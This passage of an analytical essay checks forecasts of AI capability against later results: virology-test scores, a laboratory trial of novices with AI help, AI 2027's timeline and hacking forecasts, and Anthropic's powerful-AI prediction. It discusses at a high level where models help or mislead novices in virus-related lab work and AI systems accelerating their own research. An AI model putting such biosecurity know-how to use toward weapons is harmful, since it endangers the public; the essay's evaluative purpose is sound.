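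The respondents considered 13 possible AI capabilities. For the VCT, they were asked when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists. This is harder than beating the average virologist, because team members can pool their knowledge and the best of five teams usually scores well above the average team. For instance, if team scores followed a bell curve with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of five would score about 36% on average.

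*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that most experts expected the capabilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent expected AI to reach the threshold on the VCT after 2030. The researchers tested the teams only after the survey, and found that AI had already passed it. They think AI can probably also perform strongly on long written questions about biological threats, another capability in the study.

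A median date after 2030 allows for an earlier one, but it implies little probability of a result as early as o3's, which the institute places "in the months after" the survey. If the monthly chance is constant, as in the NCSC example, a forecaster who in January 2025 gave a 50% chance of AI matching the experts by the end of 2030 would have given only about 4% to the first four months (1 − 0.5^(4/72)). All 68 respondents were forecasting the same event, so this counts as one large miss.

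### Misjudging the present and misjudging the trend

A forecaster can be years out on a date like this by misjudging how good AI already is, or by misjudging how fast it is improving. The model releases help to separate the two errors. This table combines SecureBio's results with the percentiles that AI Frontiers reports:

| Model | Date | VCT score | Share of virologists it outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
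| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | – | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 89% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (before release) | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher than the median virologist on the test almost a year before the survey, and the reasoning models of late 2024 widened the lead. Nobody had published these scores when the respondents gave their forecasts.

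If scores rise in a roughly straight line, the number of months until AI reaches the threshold is

T = (B − S) / r

where B is the threshold, S is the best current score, and r is the number of points gained per month. The threshold can't have been above 43.8%, since o3 reached it. The best score in January 2025 was at least 33.6%. In the year after o3, the record rose by 8.2 points, or about 0.7 a month.

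On these numbers, a forecaster who knew the models' current scores and expected the pace of that later year would have predicted that AI would reach the threshold in about April 2026, a year late. The median respondent was more than five and a half years late, so by this calculation knowing the current scores would have removed about four-fifths of the error. A forecaster who started from 33.6% and predicted the end of 2030 would have had to expect less than two points of progress a year, about a fifth of what followed. A forecaster who believed existing models would score zero but got the later pace right would have predicted the spring of 2030.

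Smaller errors about both the models' current score and their pace of improvement could also produce the same forecast. Someone who thought the best models scored 20% and would improve at half the actual pace would have forecast late 2030. Correcting either belief alone would have moved the date to 2027, though correcting the score would have helped slightly more. Misjudging the present therefore accounts for between about half and four-fifths of the error, and the higher figure seems more plausible. SecureBio had the test and was still surprised to find that models had overtaken experts a year earlier. When it asked some of the virologists who had worked on the test whether they used language models in their work, all of them said no. Those virologists may not have been in the forecasting study, but biologists who don't use the models would have little chance to notice how good they had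 become.

Respondents may also have overrated the virologists. A forecaster who knew the models' scores and the later pace of improvement exactly, but expected the best team to score 80%, would have predicted September 2030. People at SecureBio were surprised by how poorly individual experts did, which suggests that this error was common, though the study's results don't show how common.

Testing the current models and a group of experts would have fixed most of the forecast error without changing the expected rate of progress. The outdated Cybench score in the AI Digest survey was a milder case of the same problem. SecureBio now publishes its scores on a public dashboard, so forecasters who start from those scores have less reason to add years of progress to correct for the 2025 miss.

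### The forecast of risk

The study's best-known forecasts are of the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the annual risk in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the VCT in the first quarter of 2026. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The 1.5% is a conditional forecast, so it says nothing about how likely the condition is. A person can be wrong about when a river will flood and right about how much damage the flood will do. The late date is more of a problem for the 0.3%. If E is an epidemic in 2028 and C is AI reaching the threshold by early 2026, then

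P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(not C) × P(E given not C)

Someone who put the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk given C at 1.5% could not have put P(C) above 20%, because C alone would then contribute more than 0.3%. The two published figures are group medians, so they may not be consistent with each other as one person's estimates would be. But they suggest that the 0.3% baseline depended on the threshold being years away. Now that AI has passed it, 1.5% is a better estimate than 0.3% for a reader who trusts these experts.

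That substitution needs care because respondents who imagined AI matching the top team by early 2026 may have been imagining a far more capable system than o3, or much faster progress in every field. If AI passed the threshold partly because virologists scored poorly, those respondents might reasonably lower their 1.5%. Others could raise it because models have continued to improve. The error about the date justifies asking them again, but it doesn't show whether their answers should rise or fall.

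Another result from the study suggests that the risk figures are rough. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. That is slightly lower than the figure for a good score on a written test, even though making the virus requires real laboratory work. With stronger safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, that estimate fell to 0.4%. Most forecasters in a later study slightly lowered their risk estimates after seeing the results of a laboratory trial with novices, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

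Events in 2028 are unlikely to show which estimate is more accurate. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% under the lower estimate and 98.5% under the higher one, so it would barely favour the lower estimate. An epidemic would favour the higher estimate by five to one if investigators could establish that people had caused it.

### The latest scores

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filters for biological content turned off. The model scored 52.0% on the full test, the highest score SecureBio had recorded, and outperformed every virologist who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the first model to do so. Comparing models with individual virologists therefore no longer shows whether the best models are improving.

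A revised version of the test followed in July 2026, with 279 questions, 107 of them text-only. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results on the text-only questions for 13 open-weight models. GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T at 55.5%, then DeepSeek V4 Pro and Reflection's own Beam, both at 52%. Experts scored 21.1%. These results are not comparable with GPT-5.5's 52.0%, because the questions changed and the models did not have to interpret images. They are relevant to the study's 0.4% scenario, in which the safeguards included a requirement to keep the most advanced models closed, because at least six open-weight models now score more than twice as high as the experts.

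The test has become a weak way to rank the leading models, even though no model scores close to 100%. It has only 107 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of almost five points. That makes the six-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 hard to interpret, even though both models answered the same questions. Kimi K3 also tied with its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, at 50.5%, although it led all 13 models on two other biology tests in the same report.

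The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. During its original tests, SecureBio found a few questions on which models' answers consistently differed from the answer key, and it began to doubt whether expert opinion was still a reliable standard. If the key is wrong on some of these questions, a better model could lose points for correct answers.

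## Forecasts of a laboratory trial with novices

By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 could outscore almost every virologist on a written test. That summer Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether such models could help novices do laboratory work. Before the results came in, 77 people forecast them. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete all the main tasks, but only 5.2% did.

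### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial of 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the relevant methods. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups worked without human guidance in an equipped laboratory, four hours a day for eight weeks.

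Together, the five tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a virus that is relatively safe to study because it cannot reproduce unaided. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The other two were a warm-up task, measuring small volumes of liquid, and a final task, measuring genetic material. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

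The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. The group had o3 from the start but GPT-5 only for the last two weeks.

### Results by task

Five people in the internet group completed all three core tasks, and four in the AI group did. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

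| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. In the full groups, the difference fell just short of significance (P = 0.059). Growing cells was also one of four tasks that Hong and colleagues tested separately as secondary outcomes. If AI had made no difference to any of the four, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be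 about one in five (1 − 0.941^4 ≈ 0.22).

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of 22. This count is limited evidence because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a few more capable people in one group could put it ahead on almost every step. A model based on how far each person got is more informative, and it gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

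After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in a single statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimate that novices with AI are about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.3 times as likely to complete all the core tasks (0.69 to 2.35). A modest benefit is the most likely explanation, but the results are also consistent with no benefit. Unplanned analyses usually call for some suspicion, though the researchers report that other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates.

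### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so one or two more could have changed the result. Had two more people in the AI group finished, that group would have been ahead. The ratio of the two success rates is

(4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The median forecasts of 27% and 12% imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside that interval. The trial therefore does not rule out the relative benefit that forecasters expected.

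The trial rules out the 27% success rate that forecasters expected with AI. If that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Their 12% forecast for the internet group fits the results better, since five or fewer successes among 76 people would happen about 9% of the time at that rate. The forecasters also expected AI to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but a gain of more than about seven is hard to reconcile with the data.

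A seven-point gain would still be large, since it would roughly double the success rate of people without AI. The trial would probably have missed an effect of that size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which were even more optimistic than the forecasts. They calculate that, at the success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

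Random assignment may also have affected the result more than the group sizes suggest. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. Taking that into account, if success at producing the virus had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have completed all the core tasks. The actual shares were higher in both groups, so success was probably concentrated among a few people who were good at all the tasks. Random assignment could easily have put one or two more of them in the internet group.

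### What the forecasters got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These are the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
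| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

Across all respondents, the forecast for novices using AI was about 22 points too high. About five of those points came from overestimating what novices could do with the internet alone, and the other 16 or so from overestimating what AI would add. The virologists overestimated the internet-only group by 23 points and the gain from AI by about 11. They expected a smaller relative gain from AI than the superforecasters did, so their poor result is only weak evidence that they were too impressed by AI.

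The ranking of the groups is uncertain. The virologists' median forecast for the AI group was 40%, compared with 20% for everyone else, but a gap that large could have arisen by chance (p = 0.065). The evidence that superforecasters differed from the two expert groups is weaker, with p-values of 0.24 for the forecast with AI and 0.73 for the forecast without it. When the institute repeatedly resampled the responses, the groups came out in the same order more than 75% of the time. The institute calls this ordering robust, but that seems too strong, since up to a quarter of the resamples could have changed it. All the groups were also forecasting the same trial, so one unusual result would affect every score.

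But the result was too low for chance to explain, even compared with the superforecasters' estimate of 16%. If the true success rate had been 16%, the probability of four or fewer successes in the AI group would have been less than 1%.

Forecasters badly underestimated how well AI would score on the virology test, but forecasters for this trial overestimated how much models with such scores would help a novice. Raising the trial forecasts to correct for the virology error would therefore have made them less accurate.

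The institute surveyed the respondents again three months later, and 65 replied. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, so the institute overstated the change when it said that most had lowered them. The respondents treated such trials as relevant to risk, but they expected AI to increase harm by less than it increased success in a trial. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, a fivefold difference, their median estimate of the risk would roughly double, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

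### Why the models helped so little

The AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some of the work, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging by eye whether they are healthy, is probably easier to learn by watching someone do it. And 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so the models could work only from those participants' descriptions. People who used the models more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit.

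As the trial went on, participants without AI became more confident that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less confident that it did. The participants who hadn't used AI overestimated its help, much as the forecasters had.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words, so improving the written advice would make little difference. But SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's roundup of biosecurity writing, *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. This suggests that missing tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

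Hong and colleagues saw this most clearly in the DNA task, the only one in which the AI group had a lower success rate. The models could give step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they also had to analyse sequences and recommend specific materials, and they often got these wrong. Participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, is quoted in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A beginner may spend days on a mistake that an expert might catch.

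This matters for newer models because developers can reduce wrong advice even if novices' manual skills don't improve. As with the many-step attacks on AISI's cyber ranges, slightly better advice at each step could greatly raise the chance of completing the whole procedure. This effect is weaker in the trial because participants could start again after a failure, but success rates could still stay low through several generations of models and then climb quickly. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, more accurate advice will help much less.

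The transcripts can't show how much each obstacle contributed, because someone who received bad advice might have failed anyway for lack of skill. A new trial with more accurate models would help separate the two.

### Larger gains on a computer

Novices gained far more from AI on biology tasks done on a computer than on laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study by the research division of Scale AI, an American AI company, with SecureBio and two universities. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scale AI also reports that the assisted novices outperformed trained experts on several of the sets.

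The lower end of that interval, 2.63, is just above the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval for a typical task. The results differ partly because participants can submit the model's answer as their own on a computer-based test, whereas in a laboratory they have to carry it out.

A multiplier can also make a modest level of skill sound impressive. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, accuracy was about 5% without the models and 17% with them, so the assisted novices still got most of the problems wrong. (These rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably reflects a statistical adjustment.) The laboratory forecasters had expected a gain of 15 percentage points, close to the gain of about 12 here, so their forecast would have been fairly good for this study.

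The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. On SecureBio's virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% by themselves. The questions probably differed from those in SecureBio's own tests, where the highest score as of April 2026 was 52%. If the novices had copied the best model's answers, they would have scored about twice as high. Some novices must have asked the wrong questions or overruled correct answers.

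The models' score fell by about half when novices had to get the answers out of them, even before any laboratory work. Anyone forecasting uplift from test scores has to allow for this loss as well as for the difficulty of the physical work. The loss may shrink as people get used to the models and the software improves, which could raise uplift even in a year when test scores don't rise.

### DNA design and other tests of models alone

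RAND has tested models on DNA design, one of the tasks on which they gave the trial's participants inadequate help. It asked eight leading models to design DNA segments, operate a machine that makes DNA, and write laboratory protocols. ThinkTankWeekly's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) reports that performance varied, but every model designed biologically coherent segments in some attempts.

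This is evidence that the models' mistakes in DNA work do not reflect a fixed limit. Success "in some attempts" may be enough for a researcher who can recognise a good design, but a beginner who can't tell the designs apart needs the model to be reliable. The test also had no human participants, so it measured capability and not uplift.

A later RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), found a similar lack of reliability. It tested whether seven models could choose and operate specialised biology software, which normally takes expertise. Many scored around 80% on plain questions about which program suits which job, but all seven did worse when the question came inside a realistic research scenario. Most could not run the software consistently, and they often failed because they mishandled data. Extra biological detail in the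 instructions didn't reliably help, so even an expert might struggle to get dependable results.

AISI's results are more favourable to AI. Novices with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan, and Transformer reports that novices in AISI's internal studies completed difficult laboratory tasks with a language model's help. Their success alone does not establish uplift, because novices can also succeed without AI, as five did in Active Site's trial, compared with four who had it. AISI's finding that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments is stronger evidence, and suggests that AI may be most useful to someone whose experiment is already under way.

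### Forecasts for a repeat

After learning the results, the forecasters predicted what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The 2030 figure is lower than the 12% they had originally expected from novices without AI.

For 2026, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. The forecasters had used the first result, four successes out of 77, almost unchanged as their estimate for the next one. But that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 13%, and the models have changed a great deal since the summer of 2025. The new forecasts may be too low by as much as the old ones were too high.

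The forecasts may also prove right if tacit knowledge is the main barrier. Another trial of the same size would not reliably detect a small improvement. If the true success rate had doubled from 5% to 10%, the trial would still have about a one in ten chance of producing four or fewer successes again. A rise to 25% would be easy to detect.

Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with that year's models. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), calls for two such trials a year and thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of full-time effort. Four leading models were released while it was running, and the results came out six months after the last session. A trial on this schedule measures uplift from models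 that many users have already replaced.

The same author cautions that trials could understate or overstate how much AI helps in the real world. Outside a trial, people might have months to learn how to use a model, and other developers might build tools around it. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and let participants do them separately. A person working alone would have to arrange all of that. These differences make the trial's low success rates a poor estimate of how many people could complete a whole project, with or without AI.

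### How Anthropic rates its newer models

Developers have to judge newer models without a repeat of the trial. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and provide "operational support" on others, according to Hindustan Times. That is a stronger claim than reporting a high test score, but it leaves unclear how much the model would help a beginner.

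Anthropic's formal thresholds for chemical and biological risk concern the dangerous help a model can give, so they are closer to uplift than to test scores. One of them, CB-2, covers novel chemical or biological weapons. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

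These statements are compatible with Active Site's result because they concern different people. A well-resourced group can hire someone who spots bad advice and has the practical skills the novices lacked, so it may gain more from the same model, even if it needed less help to begin with. METR's author thinks trials with teams of experts are feasible but will be much harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

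## AI 2027 and Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In the spring of 2025, two organisations published forecasts that predicted much faster progress than the survey medians. The AI Futures Project described AI systems taking over their own development during 2027. Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in late 2026 or early 2027. Neither period is over, but readers can check much of what should have happened by now if the forecasts are right.

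### The scenario and its authors' own dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its AI automates coding around the start of 2027 and develops into superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, over that year.

*AI 2027* was later updated with a note that 2027 was the most likely single year in its authors' estimates, and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of automated coding before 2027, 20% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 8% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that automated coding will arrive later than in a scenario set in 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timeline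 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors started writing. Grading the scenario is therefore not quite the same as grading what its authors believed when they published it.

### From time horizons to a date

The dates come partly from a supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). It forecasts when a company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for every research engineer it employs, using 5% of its computing power.

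Their simpler method counts the doublings needed to get from the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes, to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median estimate of the required horizon was ten working years, or 20,000 hours, which is about 16.3 doublings away. If each doubling took 4.5 months, their median estimate, reaching that horizon would take 73 months from March 2025, until the spring of 2031.

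Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doublings would speed up, each taking 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

T = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n)

For 16.3 doublings, this gives 37 months, or the spring of 2028. T can never exceed 45 months, so on this assumption AI reaches a horizon of any length by the end of 2028. Assuming a shrinking doubling time instead of a constant one makes the date for 16.3 doublings three years earlier.

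Lifland and Jurkovic ran many simulations with different values for these quantities. They added about four months for making the coder cheap and fast enough, subtracted about one because companies have better models in-house than they release, and allowed for AI speeding up its own development. Lifland's median from this model was August 2027. About five weeks later, in May 2025, it moved 18 months to February 2029, mainly because they had corrected the model after an outside critic suggested changes. The largest correction was a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research.

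Lifland put more weight on a second model. It estimates when AI would master RE-Bench, the machine-learning engineering benchmark, then adds time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as very large codebases and projects without ready-made tests. Lifland's median from this model was December 2028, later revised to March 2030. In December 2025 the team also disclosed a coding error that had shifted the model's median by about nine months. After accounting for factors outside the models, Lifland's median in April 2025 was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters they consulted gave 2033.

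### How the authors graded the scenario

In early 2026, Eli Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In effect,

pace = time the scenario allowed for a change / time the change took

For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, so its valuation rose at roughly a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion.

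The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. However, seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which Lifland did not want to dominate the result. On coding time horizons, the pace was 1.04 times that of a typical model run at the scenario's speed and 0.66 times that of the originally published curve, which contained an error.

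A good match on time horizons in 2025 was also weak support for the scenario. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, a 15-minute horizon grows to 60 minutes in nine months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it grows to 65 minutes. No measurement of time horizons is precise enough to detect that difference. By December 2027, the horizon is about one working week under the first assumption and about 37 working weeks under the second, so most of the data that could distinguish the two assumptions come late in the period.

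Lifland later revised the 65% to about 75%. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead gave a range of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on which metrics they used and how they averaged them. Part of the increase may be because they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, which was one of the scenario's clearest overestimates.

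To turn a pace into a new date, the AI Futures Project stretches the time between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027, when its AI automates coding:

date = 2025.25 + 1.75 / pace

By this method, progress at 90% of the scenario's pace would bring automated coding in March 2027, 75% would bring it in mid-2027, and 65% at the end of 2027. Even at 65%, the scenario's date would be off by less than a year. The method assumes that the pace so far will continue, but Lifland expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. With that adjustment, the 65% pace gave mid-2028.

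AI 2027's authors choose the metrics, the weights and sometimes the data used to grade their forecast. For AI's effect on the speed of software research, they had to compare the forecast with their own later estimates, and it scored only 17%. One of them replied on Second Thoughts, a blog that had discussed the figure, that most of the shortfall came from a lower estimate of where AI had been in early 2025 rather than from slower growth since. When they wrote AI 2027, METR had not yet published its finding that AI slowed experienced programmers down. In this case self-grading made the forecast look worse, and Lifland also chose a lower headline figure than he could have defended. But an outsider who made other reasonable choices could get 60% or 90%.

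The newest evidence is more favourable to the scenario. Its security supplement assumes that AI will double the pace of AI research by December 2026, and in November METR reported a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic. If the two figures measure the same thing, this part of the scenario was on time. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines after METR's report. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the project now thinks AI that can fully automate AI research is more likely than not to arrive in 2027, while Zvi himself puts the chance somewhat below 50%. Naam, however, reports that between June and October the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than in the scenario.

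### AI 2027's hacking forecasts

The scenario's forecasts for hacking have held up better than its forecasts as a whole. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, gave these figures for the leading company's best internal model:

| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (estimate) | 40% | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours |
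| April 2027 | – | 24 hours |
| August 2027 | – | 400 hours |
| December 2027 | – | 200,000 hours |

The Cybench scores allow ten attempts per task, at no more than the cost of human labour. The hacking horizon is the time a top five-person team would need for tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. Dean estimated it from the fastest human team's time on each Cybench task, then reduced the result because competition tasks are better specified than real hacking and always have a solution.

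The forecast for December 2025 was 80%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82%. The forecast was probably a little too low, since Opus 4.5 had only one attempt per task and more attempts usually help. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on a smaller, easier subset of the tasks, many months before Dean expected AI to complete the full set.

The five-hour horizon is harder to check. Dean counts one hour of a five-person team's work as five expert hours, so five hours for the team is about 25 expert hours. That is slightly more than the 20 hours AISI estimates for its simulated corporate network, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in the spring. That result and GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the harder Zero Energy range suggest that hacking ability was on or ahead of Dean's schedule, although two test networks cannot establish a horizon.

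That record is of little use in judging the figures for 2027. In Dean's forecast, the horizon doubles every four to five months during 2026, then grows 40,000-fold in the following year, or doubles about every 24 days. He expected this because he tied hacking ability to the scenario's explosive acceleration of AI research. Without that acceleration, the 2027 figures would be far too high, even if every earlier figure had been right.

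Dean was less accurate about defence. He expected the leading American company to protect its models against criminal syndicates and insiders by December 2026. The AI Futures Project judged in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached that level of security overall, though they might be closer if judged only on how well they protect the models themselves.

### What Anthropic predicted

Anthropic made its forecast in March 2025, in recommendations to the White House's science and technology office. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, quotes the forecast: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Redwood also points out that Anthropic was less definite in its formal submission, where it wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Redwood assumes that Anthropic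 meant a probability of about 50%.

The definition comes from an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and able to prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch. It would use a computer, the internet, audio and video as a remote worker does, but with more skill than the best humans. It would carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. Its developer could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

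By December 2026, AI had met parts of this definition. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts on a test of research judgement, at about a thirtieth of their cost per attempt. The test's eight tasks covered the design and interpretation of experiments, but not the choice of problems. AI had also outscored every virologist who took SecureBio's test. These results are narrower than the definition's standard of surpassing Nobel Prize winners in most fields. METR's staff also found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed for them.

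AI falls short of the definition most clearly in computer use. The definition requires AI to do such work better than any human, but METR's time horizons for computer use are still far shorter than those for software.

Autonomy depends on the kind of task. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research expected a 50% time horizon of years or even decades by the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days, so an employer could not rely on AI to finish a month's work. AI may be closer to meeting the definition on speed, since AI systems were already about five times as fast as people on METR's tasks in early 2025, according to Lifland and Jurkovic. Outsiders have no good way to estimate how many copies a company could run.

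### Redwood's criticism

In late 2025, Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. It translated the definition of powerful AI into observable abilities. AI would have to automate AI research almost completely, along with the remote work in most scientific fields and the vast majority of office jobs that can be done remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Redwood would consider the forecast false.

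Waiting that long would be unhelpful, so Redwood worked out what should happen earlier if Anthropic was right. It compressed the AI 2027 timeline to about 60% of its length. On that schedule, AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times as fast by June and five times as fast by September, and would automate their work by December.

Progress seems to have fallen behind that timeline. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (spring 2026) estimated the speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. Kokotajlo's median in August was a twofold speed-up for coding. However, a survey of Anthropic staff in April gave an average of four times, which would have been ahead of the timeline. The AI Futures Project thinks that employees probably overestimate the effect. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR considers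 that too low.

Redwood mainly argued that Anthropic's forecast required progress far above existing trends. It extended METR's trend and expected an 80% time horizon of about three hours at the end of 2026, but the reported horizon had already passed three hours in May. Redwood's forecast of the time horizon was therefore too low, but Redwood was probably right that Anthropic's forecast was too high. Both can be true because Redwood also expected a long gap between AI doing well on benchmark tasks and automating a whole job. It estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times as productive, overall AI progress might be only about 70% faster, because computing power and other kinds of work would still limit it.

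Redwood took fairly seriously the objection that a trend fitted to earlier models might be a poor guide, because AI had gone from almost no ability to do software engineering on its own to being reasonably good at it in about 18 months. This made Redwood less certain, but it still thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not, even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of 2026.

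If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, that will favour Redwood's 6% over a forecast of 50% by only about two to one (0.94/0.50), whereas its arrival in time would favour Anthropic's forecast by more than eight to one (0.50/0.06). One failed forecast at 50% would be a poor reason to dismiss Anthropic's judgement. But Amodei also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest, and Redwood believed this had not happened.

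Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered Redwood directly. Its co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly the same view. Late in 2026, according to NDTV, Clark wrote that AI capable of fully improving itself was now more likely to become possible in 2027, not 2028 as he had previously thought. On Redwood's reading, powerful AI can already automate AI research, which makes Clark's earlier date hard to reconcile with the company's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. Even his new date may be later than that forecast.

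### Whose forecasts count

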